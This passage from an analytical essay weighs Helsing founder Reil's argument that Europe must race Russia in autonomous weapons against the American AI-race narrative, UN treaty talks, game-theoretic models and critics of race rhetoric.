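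Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference in November and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. A Reuters dispatch in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia was the most obstructive, as Reil would expect, but the United States, a large democracy, also opposed binding rules.

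China's declared position sounds stricter than it is. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but one of the characteristics it listed was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. China has also avoided softer commitments. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on responsible military AI, but Reuters reported that neither China nor the United States signed.

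A country can refuse an international agreement and still limit its own military AI. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in military AI, though that phrase does not mean a person must approve each attack. A government could also reject a treaty because it expected Russia to sign and then cheat. Reil could defend the United States with that argument, but the American delegation gave a different reason.

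### What armies do in war

How a country fights is better evidence of its red lines than how it votes at the UN. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, but not widely, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). That is too little evidence to show that autocracies use them more freely than democracies do. Terminal guidance, which Ukraine uses heavily, does not count as an independent strike because a person has already chosen the target.

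Russia's treatment of civilians is much better documented. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson, in southern Ukraine, amounted to the crime against humanity of murder. Every one of those drones had a human in the loop who could see the people under attack through its camera, and this did not protect them.

This supports Reil's belief that Russia does not share democracies' red lines, and it is stronger evidence than anything Russian diplomats have done. But the red line Russia crossed at Kherson concerns whom an army may attack, and an army can cross it with or without autonomous weapons. Democracies could defend that line without giving their own drones more freedom to choose targets.

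China has no comparable record, because the PLA has not fought a war since 1979. The Georgetown researchers suspect that the PLA may be tempted to use AI in place of its weak and inexperienced officers, since China's leaders do not trust the chain of command. The worry is reasonable, but leaders who distrust their officers might be just as reluctant to trust AI.

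## How does his argument compare with the wider story of an AI race?

Reil's argument resembles a story that American executives and officials have told since about 2017, in which the United States and China are racing to build the best AI and democracy depends on America winning. In both, democracies must stay ahead of autocracies, but the two differ on what the lead is for, who threatens it and how to keep it.

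### The American version

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the story to a 2017 Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In August 2021 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote for Project Syndicate that AI "underpins the current contest of values between democracy and authoritarianism". He called China a peer competitor. That year a US government commission he chaired recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment.

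On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*, in which he wrote, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. In an accompanying letter, which Scale AI published, he described "a new kind of technological arms race" and claimed that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use.

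Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the fullest recent statement of this story in *2028*, a paper dated 14 May 2026. It describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to automate repression at home and strengthen its armed forces. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, accuses the company in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* of treating its beliefs about China as religious doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence.

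### Four differences

| | American version | Reil's version |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | The most capable general AI | Weapons that work in large numbers despite jamming |
| Main rival | China | Russia |
| Runner | The United States | Europe |
| Remedy | Chip controls, lighter regulation, or both | Procurement and a home-grown industry |

The prize in each race affects how long a lead might last. Anthropic expects the best models to help build their successors, so a country that is ahead could pull further ahead with each generation, which would be a reason to think that latecomers cannot catch up. Reil gives the same warning about latecomers, but drones do not help build their successors, and the enemy can study any that crash. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that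 autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced AI are different problems.

The two prizes could still merge. Anthropic thinks a government whose model learns to coordinate swarms or find targets could field that ability "in weeks, not years". This is believable for new software on drones that soldiers already have, but much less so for the drones themselves, since the Pentagon has received few of those it ordered.

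Reil has the better evidence about his rival's intentions, since Russia is already at war with a European democracy. China's aims in AI are harder to read. Transformer points out that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Beijing's latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, though with far less money than their American competitors. If China isn't racing towards AGI, the American version loses much of its urgency. Reil's loses very little, because Russia is launching drones now. (Nor does a European argument about weapons have to be about Russia: Urbanski, in his commentary for RUSI, names China as the power best placed to win a war between machines.)

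In the American version of the story, Europe is barely a competitor. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence spending and the wish for sovereignty may soon challenge the assumption that only the United States and China can compete. Helsing is also competing with American companies. Köhler's warning about small European firms concerned an American competitor with up to 1,000 times their resources. He told the journalists in Munich that however clever the scientists are, the amount of money and computing power behind them "makes a big difference". He named Meta, Google and Tesla as examples of companies where people can still do leading research. According to Resilience Media, Helsing recruits much of its staff from such companies, and Reil said he never wants to sell the firm to another company.

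Schmidt and Anthropic could count an American company's victory over Helsing as a success for the democracies, whereas Reil would see a loss of sovereignty. His worry about dependence has some basis. Reinhold (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, semiconductors, and the new geopolitics of security*, notes that American export controls already oblige European firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, to follow rules that reflect American interests.

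Americans who believe in the race disagree about what to do. Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and stop those companies from copying American models by harvesting the models' answers. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Others cite China as a reason to regulate less. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

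Reil mainly asks governments to buy autonomous systems and investors to fund research before the contracts arrive. Chip controls would do little to help him, since a strike drone's compact software can run on much simpler chips than a large model needs.

### When is it best to race?

Both versions raise the security dilemma, in which one side's arming to defend itself makes its rival feel threatened and arm too. Each side can act sensibly and still end up worse off than if both had shown restraint.

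Suppose two countries must each decide whether to field weapons that choose their own targets (race) or to limit what their weapons may decide (hold back). The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing is always the better choice for each side here. If the rival holds back, racing gives 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, it gives 2 instead of 1. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term for AI companies that would like to slow down together but fear doing so alone.

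The result depends on how much a country gains by racing alone. Its weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or start a war by accident, and its advantage might soon fade. Suppose that for these reasons racing alone gives only 2.5. Holding back is now better if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races, so the decision depends on the chance, *p*, that the rival races:

- Holding back gives 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*.
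- Racing gives 2.5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 2.5 − 0.5*p*.

Holding back and racing are equally good when *p* is one third. At 20 per cent, holding back gives 2.6 and racing gives 2.4, but at 50 per cent, holding back gives 2 and racing gives 2.25. A country can therefore have good reason to race even though it would rather nobody did.

Reil's second premise is that authoritarian states probably will not share democracies' red lines. This puts *p* close to 1, so racing is best whether racing alone gives 4 or 2.5. His critics reply that *p* is not fixed, because a rival decides partly by watching what democracies do. Holding back could then be worth it even where racing alone gives 4, but only if it made the rival more than 50 percentage points more likely to hold back too. Such a large increase would be hard to achieve, especially when neither side can easily inspect the software in the other's drones.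 Talks are one way to raise that likelihood. Yang (2026) reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that the head of the UN's disarmament research institute has called for the United States and China to begin a pragmatic dialogue on military AI.

Russia may not fit the security dilemma. Such a dilemma arises between states that mainly want to be safe, and reassurance can end it. Reil thinks Russia wants territory. By his account, Europe preferred not to think about defence when Russia took Crimea, so European restraint had not pacified Russia. This is a good reason to expect Russia to keep building drones whatever Europe does. It is weaker evidence about whether Russia would let those drones choose their own targets, and weaker still about China.

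### Four objections to the race story

Some critics think the arms race metaphor itself does damage. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, examined 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. They found that all three also pursue economic growth and status, depend on cooperation across borders, and describe AI more often as a broadly useful technology than as a weapon. In their view, talk of an arms race favours speed over safety, risks escalation and leaves little hope for arms control. They prefer "geopolitical innovation race", which allows for cooperation as well as competition. The metaphor can also discourage people on the other side who want restraint. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the opening of Trump's AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for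 people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

A defender could answer, though Reil has not, that "arms race" describes strike drones better than it describes chatbots. The strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues cite also date from 2021 or earlier, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the distinction between drones and chatbots supports Reil's argument only when he is talking about weapons. When he and his colleagues extend the argument to ownership of the European AI industry, they mix security, money and status, as the three researchers found others doing.

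Haste is a more practical worry. Reinhold argues that armies now field AI before anyone has assessed it, and that changes on the battlefield take weeks instead of years. He mentions Helsing among the companies that can move this fast. Reil could reply that the enemy sets the pace in a war, and that a country that starts early has more time for testing. The HF-1 improved after soldiers complained about it, which partly supports him. But complaints from drone crews will fix a drone that misses trucks more reliably than one that attacks civilians by mistake, because the crew may not recognise the victims as civilians.

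Anthropic also accepts that close competition makes companies release models sooner and governments reluctant to regulate. It concludes that democracies need a bigger lead, so that they can be careful without falling behind. Reil wants a lead in weapons for a similar reason. In both cases a lead makes restraint easier, but whoever holds it still has to choose restraint.

The critics also point out that the people who tell the story profit from it. According to Transformer, Palantir and Scale AI warned Congress or the public about China while winning defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. In his letter, Wang asks the government to spend a larger share of its AI budget on data, which his company sells. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed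 billions from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence is Not a Race* adds that none of this requires a conspiracy, because hawks and large technology companies often want the same light regulation.

Reil's commercial interest does not refute his argument. The interest may be a result of the belief, since someone convinced that Russia would attack had a good reason to start an arms company. Reil could fairly make this reply, though he has not. His interest does affect how far anyone should rely on his word. Readers can check Russia's drone launches without Helsing's help, but they cannot do the same for Helsing's estimate that an army would use 2,000 drones a day. Commercial interest also matters when companies help to write the rules. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk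 of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay from the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that industry could bend international policy on military AI to suit itself. That warning is uncomfortable for Helsing, which argues that only those who build the technology can set its limits.

The last objection is that AI could damage democracy from within, even if democracies win. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracy spread. One explanation is that rulers gave ordinary people the vote because they needed them to fight and pay for wars. With an army of machines, rulers would no longer need people to fight, and the same technology would make it easier to suppress a revolt. On this view, Reil's weapons could defend a democracy from Russia while weakening one of the conditions that helped make it a democracy.

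A defender of Reil's argument has a good answer for the near future. Ukraine's drones still need crews, factories and taxpayers, and von Knebel himself thinks drones are unlikely to replace people in defence entirely in the near term, though he expects governments to depend less on human labour. Like Reil, he also expects autocracies to be less reluctant to use autonomous weapons. A Russian conquest would end a country's democracy far sooner than automation could. But this answer is strongest during an emergency, and the weapons will remain afterwards.

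### Can a competitor slow down alone?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, a small version of what Reil thinks democracies cannot risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

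On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model against theft and make it behave more reliably as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

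The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Three days is less than 2 per cent of a six-month lead.

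Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good.

So a leading company can slow down a little by itself, and this one's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026). That is poor evidence that it could slow down a lot. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a delay sets a company back or just fills a convenient gap in its schedule. Steven Adler,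 a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down.

Lifland would go much further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. America would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, America would try to find out its rival's intentions, whereas Reil assumes he knows them.

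Reil could fairly say that Ukraine has no time for the experiment. If battlefield conditions change about every two weeks, a drone maker that stopped work for six weeks would miss three rounds of changes. But an army can limit what its drones may decide without stopping work on them, much as Anthropic delayed one model and continued its research. The army would lose the attacks that jamming prevented, but it would still have the software if it later lifted the limits.
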